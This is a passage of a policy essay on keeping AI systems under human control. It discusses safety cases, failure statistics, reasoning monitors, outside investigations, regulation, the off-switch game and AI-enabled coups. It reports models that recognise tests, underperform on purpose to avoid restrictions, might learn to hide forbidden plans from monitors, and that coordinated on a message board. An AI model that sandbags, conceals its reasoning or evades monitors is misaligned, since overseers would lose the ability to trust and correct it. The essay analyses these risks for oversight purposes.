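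The argument from inability becomes harder to make as models improve. The argument from controls requires developers to attack their own safeguards and show that they hold, and OpenAI's did not hold. To show that a model would not cause harm, developers need to know how it behaves when nobody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now regularly recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

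Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, its failures can be too rare for tests to reveal. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. The developer would need about three million runs without a dangerous failure to lower the limit to one in a million. A safety case therefore also has to rest on barriers that work when the model fails, such as isolation from the internet and a monitor that can halt the agent.

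Reading an agent's written reasoning is one of the best monitoring methods available, and investigators used it to reconstruct the July attack. But if developers penalize a model in training for writing down forbidden plans, it may learn to carry them out without writing them down. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the monitor's findings out of training, though they then lose an obvious way to correct the model.

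The July incident also provided an early trial of outside investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had unusually good access, receiving about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, although its agents had started using the message board in May and the company suspects that earlier training reinforced the behaviour.

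METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these might take months and would cover, among other things, which training produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this work continuously and see near misses that never become public. Banking is a useful model. American regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but these examiners have legal powers and the banks cannot remove them. An AI evaluator who needs the company's invitation may hesitate to publish bad news.

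California's law falls between these two approaches. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The state can learn of a problem from these disclosures, but it mostly sees what the developer reports.

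Checking another country's developers is harder still. Large training runs need data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so a government could probably detect some violations of an agreed pause. But it could not tell from outside whether people control a finished model, just as it could not with nuclear launch software. An inspector would need access to the model, its training records and its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists verification, secure evaluation facilities and the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research priorities. Governments that want to make proof of controllability an international condition are therefore asking for something science can't yet provide, but they could already require isolation, incident reports and access for inspectors.

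### Could control become impossible?

Some researchers doubt that better methods will solve this. People can supervise a system only if they can judge its work, and a far more capable system may produce plans that nobody understands. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will harm people. They based this on a classic result in computer science, that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

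Engineers can avoid the problem this proof identifies by building only systems they know how to check, rather than trying to judge every possible program. Civil engineers similarly avoid designs whose loads they cannot calculate. But developers cannot fully predict what today's training processes will produce, so nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that can be checked in this way.

Another approach is to give a system a reason to accept human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a machine that wants what its user wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose that it considers an action that would be worth 10 to the user if welcome and cost 8 if not. Let *q* be the probability that the action is welcome and *p* the chance that the user judges it wrongly. Asking first is better than simply acting if

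8 × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) > 10 × *q* × *p*.

The left side is the harm the user prevents by correctly refusing, and the right side is the benefit lost by wrongly refusing. If the machine puts the chance that the action is welcome at 50 per cent, it should ask any user who errs less than 44 per cent of the time. If it puts the chance at 95 per cent, it should ask only a user who errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. The machine therefore has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more capable and confident while its user stays the same. The model also assumes that the machine's goal is to serve its user, whereas OpenAI's agents were pursuing a score.

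Developers hope to extend human judgement with other AI systems, for example by having a trusted weaker model monitor a stronger one. It is too early to say whether that will work for systems much more capable than people. If it does not, a principle of human control would forbid building them, which is in effect what the superintelligence statement proposes. So the objection makes the principle more demanding but does not refute it.

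### Control by whom?

A perfectly controllable system would create a different danger, because it would obey whoever controlled it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace these people and let a small group, or even one person, seize power. A company's leaders or a government might also secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and that system could pass every test of whether people can direct, correct and stop it.

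Current rules give little weight to the risk of concentrated power. The EU's code lists it as an example of a risk that companies should consider, but not as one of the four they must always assess. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon could use its model, and lost the contract.

One response is to spread the technology widely. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing models openly would prevent a few companies from concentrating power. But a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't recall the copies or make users install a correction. Open release therefore weakens both the developer's power over users and its ability to stop the system.

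A developer can also divide control without giving the system to everyone. It could require several people from different departments to approve changes to a model's goals, let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties, and train the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This training would make the model slightly less controllable in the ordinary sense, because it would refuse some orders even from its owner. Most people would accept that, as they do when a soldier disobeys an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. But the developer must still be able to shut the model down, because it may also refuse for bad reasons.
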